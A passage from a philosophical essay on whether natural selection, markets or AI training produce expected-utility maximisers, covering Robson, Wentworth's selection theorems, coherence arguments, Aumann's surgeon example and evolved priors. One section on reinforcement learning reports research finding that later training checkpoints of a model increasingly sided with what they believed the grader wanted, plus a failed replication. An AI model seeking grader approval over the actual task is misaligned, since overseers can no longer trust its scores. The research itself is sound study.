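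But selection also removes some undominated options. Animals that always choose A leave no offspring in state 2, so their type dies out the first time state 2 occurs. The same happens in state 1 to animals that always choose C.

The weights that fit the survivors' choices can also differ from the actual frequencies of the states. Suppose state 1 occurs in 80% of generations. By Robson's criterion for shared risk, the fastest-growing type has 60% of its members choosing B and 40% choosing A. It averages 4.8 offspring in state 1 and 1.8 in state 2, and grows about 3.9-fold per generation. A and B can both be best only if w, the weight on state 1, is exactly 3/5. An observer who applied Wald's theorem would therefore give state 1 a probability of 60%, although its actual frequency is 80%. An animal that used the correct frequency to maximise its own expected offspring would always choose A,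 and its type would die out.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study a case where the gap is even larger. Copies of an AI agent choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%. Every copy faces the same state, and only copies that took the rewarded action reproduce. As with the animals that turn white for the winter, the population grows fastest if its shares match these frequencies, with 80% of the copies doing the task. The reward is the same for either action, so a mixture of them can be best only if both states have a weight of 1/2, even though one state occurs 80% of the time.

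Brennan and colleagues prove that the growth lost by dividing the copies in any other way equals D, the measure that Blume and Easley use for errors in traders' beliefs. With a 60/40 split, for example, the population grows about 9% more slowly per generation. The best shares match the frequencies exactly only if copies that take the wrong action leave no successors. In the five-option example, copies that take B leave some successors even when B is the wrong action, so the best split there isn't 80/20.

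So the second step of the general argument is correct in these cases, but it shows only that the surviving population acts as if it maximises expected utility for some weights. Its individual members may still choose in ways that no one who knew the real frequencies and wanted the most offspring would choose.

### Wentworth's programme

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a research programme to find what he called selection theorems. A selection theorem describes what agents will be like if they do well under some selection pressure, such as natural selection, the need to make a profit, or the training of an AI system. Wentworth wanted to know how such agents behave, and also what kind of thing their goals and beliefs are, how these interact, and how they relate to the physical world. For example, a goal might consist of one utility function or several, and it might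 concern the state of the world or only the agent's own observations.

*Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), an introduction to the programme, describes two robots that mop and polish floors. One prefers a polished floor until it has applied the polish, then prefers the floor without it, so it gets stuck putting polish on and taking it off. The other ranks floors the same way whatever state the room is in, so it finishes and moves on. Someone who keeps the better prototypes will end up with robots of the second kind, even if she has never thought about how a robot should represent its goals.

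Wentworth regards many older results as selection theorems, including Savage's theorem, Dutch book arguments and the complete class theorem. He and others call these coherence theorems. Most of them aren't about selection and show only that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility does worse than it could. To apply them to selection, we have to assume that the selection process will find the better alternative. That assumption can be false, since Alchian's firms only have to beat their actual rivals to survive. Wentworth finds the Kelly rule especially interesting because it is directly about selection. We can use it to predict who will end up with the money, although it doesn't give anyone a reason to want logarithmic utility.

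Another theorem on his list concerns beliefs. Suppose an agent observes something now, can store only a summary of it, and will learn later which decision it has to make. If the possible decisions are varied enough, the smallest summary that never leads to a worse choice contains the same information as the Bayesian probabilities of the states. For example, if a rustle and a smell each mean a 31% chance of a predator, an animal can store both as the same warning. If a loud crack means a 60% chance, the animal must store that separately, because it may later face a choice in which fleeing is half as bad as being caught. It should then flee after the crack but not after the rustle.

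This result would give an observer a reason to expect something like probabilities inside a successful agent, not just in a description of its choices. But it holds only when memory is scarce and the agent faces many different decisions. An animal that only has to decide whether to run needs to store just one instruction, either to run or not to run.

### The need for a resource

Wentworth thinks the existing theorems have serious problems in their hidden assumptions. *Understanding Selection Theorems* lists what a simplified coherence theorem requires. The environment must select agents by how much they obtain of some resource. The resource must be measurable, and its units interchangeable. The agents' actions must also work like bets, in which an agent may give up some of the resource now and get some back later, depending on the state of the world.

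Money in a betting market fits this description well. Other things fit it less well. A squirrel, for example, can't exchange warmth, nuts and safety at fixed rates. Reproductive fitness is a useful label in biology, but it isn't a physical quantity that animals can spend. Wentworth would like a theorem proving that selection creates something like a resource, instead of assuming one from the start.

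For example, another robot dominates the floor-polishing robot only if time, polish or electricity has value. If polish were free and nobody needed the room, the apparently wasteful robot would lose nothing by going back and forth all day.

Even with a suitable resource, the survivors needn't maximise the expected amount of it. *Understanding Selection Theorems* concludes that the best agents will be equivalent to expected utility maximisers with respect to the resource the environment selects for. If this means their utility equals the resource, the triple-paying coin is a counterexample, because maximising expected money with that coin almost certainly leads to ruin.

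Wentworth doesn't think people have utility functions. His reason is that the theorems' assumptions are too strong to apply to humans, not that the argument from selection to undominated choices is flawed.

### Agents that behave like committees

Coherence theorems also tend to assume that an agent's choices don't depend on its internal state, meaning facts about the agent that no bet covers. Financial markets are a counterexample. They deal in the kind of bets that the theorems require, and they are hard to beat. Yet economists have long known that a market often doesn't behave like any single expected utility maximiser, because its prices depend on how wealth is divided among the traders. A market in which everyone follows the Kelly rule is an exception.

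Wentworth suggested that such a system is better described as a committee whose members have different utilities. For example, suppose Ana and Ben own a bakery together and change their business plan only if neither objects. The five options are now their possible plans. The first number is Ana's utility for a plan, and the second is Ben's.

If the current plan is D, the owners will switch to B, because both of them gain. If it is A, Ana will veto a switch to B or D. If it is B or D, Ben will veto a switch to A. Since the owners refuse to switch between A and B in either direction, a single utility function would have to give A and B the same utility. By the same reasoning, A and D would have the same utility. But then B and D would also have equal utility, which contradicts the owners' willingness to give up D for B, so no single utility function fits all their choices.

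Nobody can exploit the owners, however. Every switch they accept leaves both of them at least as well off, so no series of offers can lead them to a worse plan. The plan they end up with depends on where they started. Wentworth proved a result of this kind for choices without probabilities and conjectured that it also holds when agents are uncertain about the state of the world.

### Do coherence theorems imply maximisation?

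The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or be liable to pursue dominated strategies. He focused on completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. The usual argument for this axiom is that gaps in someone's preferences make her exploitable. Suppose a woman prefers B to D but can't rank A against either of them. She might trade B for A and then A for D, ending up with something worse than she started with.

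Thornley replied that she can avoid this by never choosing an option that she ranks below one she has already turned down. Once she has given up B, she will refuse D. The policy requires some memory, but it doesn't require her to rank A. The owners of the bakery avoid the same trap by refusing the first swap.

In the same year, Wentworth and David Lorell answered that agents with incomplete preferences miss out on gains. Suppose Ana and Ben don't yet know whether their bakery will start with plan A or plan C, and think the two are equally likely. If both keep their vetoes, they will stay with whichever plan they get, which gives Ana an expected utility of 3 and Ben 2.5. If they agree now to switch to B in either case, Ana will get 4 and Ben 3. So before they know the starting plan, the veto rule is worse for both.

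The complete class theorem applies to this case too, with the committee's members in place of the states of the world. If the members have made every deal of this kind that benefits one of them without hurting another, the committee acts as if it were a single expected utility maximiser whose utility function is a weighted sum of theirs.

This reply works only if the members can make the deal before they know their starting position, agree on the odds, and trust each other to keep the deal. Ana has no reason to sign once she learns they are starting with A. Traders can make similar deals in a complete market but not always in an incomplete one. So committees may turn into single maximisers in some environments and remain committees in others. Thornley's point that committees needn't be exploitable still holds.

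Dutch book arguments have a similar gap. Someone who refuses every bet will never lose money to a bookmaker, whatever her credences are. Her policy is dominated only if somebody offers her a set of bets that can't lose and might win. A selection process will penalise her refusal if such offers are common, but not if they never occur.

Other critics object that the conclusion is too weak to be interesting. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that if utility can depend on the whole history of the world, any behaviour maximises some utility function. The stuck robot, for instance, maximises the number of times that a floor changes from polished to unpolished. Knowing that something is an as-if maximiser doesn't let us predict what it will do next unless we also know what its utility depends on. Shah thinks that coherence arguments can support conclusions about behaviour, but only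 with an extra assumption, such as that there is a money-like resource the agent doesn't value for its own sake.

One reply is that the description becomes informative when the same utilities have to explain many choices. Suppose someone picks the highest-rated restaurant when she reads one review site and the lowest-rated when she reads another. We could describe her as maximising something, perhaps because she likes good food and bad service. But if she does this with dozens of sites that measure different things, there may be no feature of the restaurants that fits all her choices. The claim that she maximises a utility that depends only on the restaurant could then be false, so it is informative if true. This answers Shah's objection only if we decide in advance what the utility may depend on, which is the kind of assumption he asked for.

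### What AI training selects for

Reinforcement learning is a form of selection, in which developers score an AI model's attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The trait need not be a desire for high scores, since a model could in principle memorise a good action for every task without representing the score. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training favours models that reason about how to obtain reward, because this habit can help with more tasks than a specialised trick can. The result requires reward-seeking to give an advantage on average and to transfer between tasks at least as well as direct skills do, and the essay describes some of the toy model's assumptions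 as strong and unrealistic. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that successive versions of one OpenAI model, taken from later in training, increasingly sided with what they had been taught their grader wanted. When vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the effect did not appear.

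## Does explaining a choice rule by selection justify it?

Many people worry more about epidemics and air accidents than about driving and diet. Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson have speculated that this tendency evolved because risks beyond a person's control tend to be shared, and selection acts more strongly against shared risks than independent ones. Lack of control would have been a rough sign of shared risk for our ancestors. Birch describes the idea in his review *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha* and thinks related ideas deserve experimental tests.

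Suppose the explanation by selection is right. A woman has to choose between a flight with a one in a million chance of killing her and a drive with a ten in a million chance. Her ancestors' success explains why she would rather drive, but it doesn't give her a reason to drive. She wants to arrive alive, and the drive is ten times as likely to kill her.

An evolutionary explanation of expected utility maximisation has the same limitation. If the rule spread because it produced the most offspring, that gives people who don't want children no reason to follow it. The same applies if it spread because it produced the most wealth and the person choosing doesn't want wealth, as a monk might not.

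Selection can also favour rules that conflict with each other. Birch reports a model by Okasha in which a population evolves to make the choices Allais described, because the two pairs of gambles differ in how much of their risk is shared. No expected utility maximiser can make both choices. So if surviving selection were enough to justify a rule, it would justify expected utility theory in some environments and violations of it in others.

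Some researchers might accept that explaining a choice rule by selection justifies it. Cosmides and Tooby (2021), in *Adaptationism*, note that psychologists took their standards of good reasoning from logic, Bayes' theorem and statistics, and ask which standards are appropriate for an evolved organism. They present adaptationism as a "meta-normative" theory, one about which norms to apply. This is a useful warning against calling a habit irrational just because it fails a textbook test. But selection favors rules that help a type spread, and these can conflict with the interests of the type's own members.

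Birch describes a Brazilian ant, *Forelius pusillus*, in which some workers seal the nest from the outside at the end of each day and die in the cold, which improves their sisters' chances of surviving. He sees a subtler conflict in Robson's example, where selection favours a gamble because its risk is independent across individuals, even though the gamble is worse for every individual who takes it. He compares the gene to an investor who fears a national crisis and persuades several companies to move abroad. The move is costly and risky for each company but protects the investor from losing everything at once. A company's manager could understand the investor's motives perfectly and still have no reason to move.

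The best reply is that the selection account was meant to explain behaviour, not to give advice. Optics explains why a straight stick looks bent in water without justifying the belief that it is bent, and this is no flaw in optics. This reply answers the criticism, but it also means that Peirce's chooser can't use the account to decide which pack to draw from.

An evolutionary explanation can still be relevant to someone who already wants what selection favoured. If she wants to avoid being poisoned, and a disgust for rotten meat kept her ancestors alive, their survival is evidence that the disgust will help her too. Selection may also have given her that desire. Okasha mentions the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gets more by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Selection may favour cooperation between relatives, and can produce it by making people care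 about their kin. Someone who loves her brother then has a reason not to betray him, and that reason would be just as good if her love had some other origin.

### Probabilities in the environment

Selection models also seem unable to explain what probability is, because most of them start with probabilities. Robson's criterion, for example, weights each environment by its probability. The usual conclusion, that the fittest type will almost certainly take over, also involves a probability. Defining probabilities as the weights that surviving animals act on would therefore be circular, much as hypothetical frequentism is when it relies on the law of large numbers.

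One solution is to use only what actually happened, as in the calculation of the two bettors' wealth from a record of tosses. We can do the same for animals. Suppose seven of ten years were good and three were bad. The bold type, whose members all leave 4 offspring in good years and 1 in bad years, has multiplied by 4⁷ × 1³ = 16,384. The cautious type, with 2.2 offspring per member every year, has multiplied by about 2,656.

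Robson's criterion gives the right ranking if we replace each probability with the share of years in which the state occurred:

- **Bold:** 0.7 × ln 4 + 0.3 × ln 1 ≈ 0.97
- **Cautious:** ln 2.2 ≈ 0.79

These are exactly the logarithms of the two types' actual growth per year. An observer can check this from counts of years and offspring alone, without assuming that the years were independent or that the weather had any probability.

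But this version can't distinguish success from luck. If good and bad years are equally likely, there is only a 17% chance of seven or more good years in ten, and the cautious type would usually win over a longer period. A biologist might want to say that the cautious type was fitter but unlucky. She can't if fitness is just growth over the actual record, for the same reason that a finite frequentist can't say that a fair coin landed heads slightly too often. The record also doesn't imply anything about the next ten years.

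The circularity rules out most selection models as definitions of probability, but it isn't a problem for someone who already has an account of probability, perhaps one based on frequencies, and wants to explain why animals avoid certain gambles.

### The surgeon's bets

So far, we have assumed that an observer who knows enough about an agent's choices can work out its probabilities and utilities. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, explains why the observer often can't, using an example that the economist Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr. Smith is a surgeon, and his wife wants to know what he really thinks of her chances. A decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome and watches which he prefers.

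Suppose that his choices fit a probability of 2/3 that she will live, with each dollar worth one unit of utility to him in either case. A bet that pays x dollars if she lives and y dollars if she dies then has an expected utility of

2/3 × x + 1/3 × y

Now double the weight on her death, from 1/3 to 2/3, and halve the utility of money if she dies. The total is

2/3 × x + 2/3 × y/2

which is the same number. The weights now add up to 4/3, so we divide both by 4/3 to turn them into probabilities. This makes them 1/2 each. It also divides the expected utility of every bet by 4/3, which can't change their order.

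| Bet | Probability 2/3 that she lives, money equally valuable either way | Probability 1/2 that she lives, money half as valuable if she dies |
|---|---|---|
| $45 in either case | 45 | 33.75 |
| $60 if she lives | 40 | 30 |
| $100 if she dies | 33.3 | 25 |

Both descriptions fit every choice he could make between such bets. The second is quite plausible, because a widower might get less pleasure from whatever he buys. But the difference between 2/3 and 1/2 could matter a great deal to his wife, who may rely on his opinion when deciding whether to have the operation.

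The method works for any number of states. We can multiply each state's probability by any positive number, divide all the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. In Wald's theorem, seeing more choices could narrow the range of possible weights, but here neither more bets of the same kind nor new evidence helps. Suppose a test gives a result that is three times as likely if the operation is going to fail. Bayes' rule changes the odds of life to death from 2:1 to 2:3 in the first description and from 1:1 to 1:3 in the second. The odds of death are still twice as large in the second, so the two descriptions continue to predict the same bets.

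Savage's theorem rules this out only if we assume that a prize has the same utility in every state, because the probabilities it gives each person are unique only under that assumption. His axioms exclude some violations of it. Suppose Mr. Smith would become more cautious as a widower, so that x dollars would then be worth only √x units to him instead of x. He thinks the operation has a 50% chance of failing and that his wife has a 10% chance of being home within a week. For a prize of $100, he would rather bet on her quick return, since 0.1 × 100 = 10 is more than 0.5 × √100 = 5. For a prize of $9, he would rather bet on the failure, since 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 is more than 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. An observer who tried both prizes would find no consistent ranking of the two events in his bets.

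Halving the utilities in one state produces no such inconsistency. In an extreme case, a political expert believes that a candidate she detests will win, and she would be too miserable to care about money if he did. She won't pay anything for a bet on him, so Savage's method implies that she thinks his victory is impossible.

Savage answered Aumann by redescribing the prizes. Mr. Smith receives "$50 and she is alive" or "$50 and she is dead" rather than just "$50", and these two prizes can have different utilities. But Savage's theorem would then require Mr. Smith to evaluate impossible acts, such as one that gives him "$50 and she is alive" if the operation kills her.

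Baccelli prefers Edi Karni and David Schmeidler's method. We ask Mr. Smith to compare imaginary lotteries with stated probabilities, such as an even chance of getting $100 with his wife alive or $20 with her dead. Since the probabilities are given, his answers reveal only his utilities. We can then combine these with his ordinary bets to work out what he believes. But nobody can offer him such a lottery, because nobody can set his wife's chances of survival. He can therefore only say what he would prefer, and Baccelli concludes that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices.

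Others have looked for more informative choices. If Mr. Smith could pay for better equipment that raised his wife's chances of survival, the amount he was willing to pay would be some evidence of how much worse he would find life without her. Baccelli objects that this can't help when the person has no influence over the event. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* considers strategies that specify an action and a bet for each possible observation. Under its axioms, we can tell from a person's choices which bets are equally good for them whatever happens, and use these to identify their probabilities. So we can sometimes separate probability from utility by observing choices, but only if the choices include more than ordinary bets.

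Unlike Mr. Smith's observer, a biologist can count things other than choices. In the earlier example, a predator was nearby on 80 of the 260 occasions when the grass rustled, and being caught reduced an animal's expected offspring by 10. She can measure both numbers, but they describe the animal's surroundings rather than its beliefs. Two animals could flee at the same rustles even if their brains represented the chances and losses differently. One brain might represent the chance of a predator as 31% and the losses correctly, while the other represents the chance as 47% and halves every loss that occurs when a predator is near. Because the animals behave identically and leave the same number of offspring, selection on this behaviour can't favour either brain.

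### Are the beliefs and desires real?

Whether there is any fact about which description of Mr. Smith is correct depends on what credences and utilities are. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* distinguishes two views. Constructivists think credences and utilities only summarise a pattern in someone's preferences, so two descriptions that fit the same preferences mean the same thing. Realists think credences are psychological states that exist independently of preferences and help cause them.

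A realist can accept that different numbers sometimes describe the same psychology. If we multiplied all of Mr. Smith's probabilities by 10, we would only be using a different unit, as when we give a length in inches instead of metres. The paper argues that the change from 2/3 to 1/2 is different. In the first description, $50 has one utility, and in the second it has two, depending on whether his wife lives. No conversion of the first utility scale can turn one number into two, so the two descriptions give him different psychologies that happen to produce the same preferences.

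Economists have often been constructivists about utility. Okasha retells a story by Bengt Hansson about a professional gambler who is offered either one copy of a book or an even chance of three copies or none. He takes the single copy. A utility theorist calls him risk-averse, because he has turned down a gamble that yields 1.5 books on average. The gambler is offended and explains that he has no use for a second copy. A constructivist sees no disagreement here, because "risk-averse" just describes the choice. A realist can say that the gambler took the single copy because he had no use for more, not because he disliked risk.

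Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that treating credences and utilities as psychologically real is better for describing what people do, but that normative decision theory needs the behavioural interpretation. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even philosophers who want to explain choices by ordinary beliefs and desires should interpret the preferences in their models behaviourally, as economists do.

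With animals and genes, it is also unclear whether there is an agent to have the beliefs. Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* discusses the habit of describing evolved things as if they had goals, interests and strategies, which could be mere anthropomorphism or a justifiable way to reason about evolution. According to Wilson's review of the same title, Okasha's answer is "a bit of both". The description is justified when an organism's traits have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness. Even a cactus can meet this biological condition, so we can say that it grows spines to protect itself without supposing that it wants anything.

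Birch thinks that this would make too many things count as agents. The parts of a watch also serve a single purpose, yet nobody finds it helpful to think of a watch as an agent. He thinks the relevant fact is that many organisms are both well adapted and flexible. A bird that could feed in either of two places really faces something like a choice, whether or not it thinks about it as a human would. With a gene, one variant spreads through a population and others disappear, though biologists sometimes imagine the gene choosing which variant to become. Birch calls this way of thinking "more richly fictional" than treating an organism as an agent.

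Birch's distinction matters for as-if maximisers because, under shared risk, selection maximises the growth of a type. A type is a maximiser only in the fictional sense, since it is the animals that choose, and as the coin-tossing examples showed, they may not be maximising their own expected offspring. Even when an animal does maximise, its brain may or may not contain anything that corresponds to the probabilities and utilities that fit its behaviour. Finding out would require evidence from inside the brain, or from how the animal handles new problems.

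### Choices without precedent

Selection can respond only to situations that have occurred, so it is harder to justify a choice rule by selection when the problem is new. Suppose two types of animal differ only in whether they would eat a certain red berry, and the berry has never grown where they live. They will leave the same number of offspring on average, so even after 1,000 generations selection will not have favoured either. If the berry then arrives, the type that eats it may be poisoned.

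Rare disasters cause a similar problem. A bold type might grow 1% faster than a cautious type in ordinary generations but have a 1 in 1,000 chance per generation of being wiped out. It has about a 90% chance of surviving the first 100 generations, and if it does, it will have grown 2.7 times as much as the cautious type. An observer who took this success as a sign of good judgement would be mistaken, since the bold type is almost certain to disappear over a long enough period.

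The most promising reply is that selection can produce general abilities as well as fixed responses. An animal that learns from experience can cope with foods its ancestors never saw. But what it learns also depends on what it assumes before it has any evidence. After getting sick from one red berry, it might avoid all red things, all berries or only that bush. Its prior assumptions correspond to a Bayesian's prior, and perhaps evolution could supply a good one.

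In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai looks for the prior, meaning the probabilities that someone should assign to possible worlds before observing anything. It is supposed to represent total ignorance, but any particular set of numbers seems to contain some information, and it is unclear where that information could have come from. One answer is that we inherit useful information in our genes. Wei Dai replies that we can trust an inherited prior only to the extent that evolution works like Bayesian updating. Our prior would then be the result of updating an earlier prior on evidence, and that earlier prior would again have to represent total ignorance.

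As with the two bettors' shares of wealth, the comparison with Bayes' rule is exact in some simple cases. Suppose one type of animal turns white in 80% of cases and another in 50%, and only white animals survive a snowy winter. After each snowy winter, the types' shares of the population change exactly as a statistician's confidence would in two hypotheses, that the chance of snow is 80% and that it is 50%. Evolution's "prior" is the mixture of types in the population at the start. An observer could count the animals of each type, so this prior is a third-person fact. But it came from whatever mutations happened to occur, and a type that never arose has a share of zero, however well it would have done. So there is no reason to think that the prior was a reasonable starting point.

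An inherited prior can still be useful. If future winters resemble past ones, animals descended from many generations of survivors will be well prepared for them, even if the original mixture was arbitrary. But the inheritance can't establish that the future will resemble the past in the relevant way. A person facing something without precedent has to decide which earlier cases it resembles, which is the reference class problem again.

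Wei Dai leans towards a different interpretation, in which all possible worlds are real and a world's probability measures how much someone cares about it. One attraction is that people are allowed to care about arbitrary things. It also fits the arithmetic of Mr. Smith's bets, where low probability and low concern had the same effect on his choices.

A commenter objected that if probabilities are a matter of caring, he might as well care only about the worlds in which everything goes his way. One reply was that people don't have such preferences. If he wouldn't put all his money into lottery tickets after hearing a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real, he presumably already cares about the worlds in which he would lose. This may describe his behavior well, but it makes probability depend entirely on the person choosing, and his choices would be the only thing an observer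 could count to discover it.
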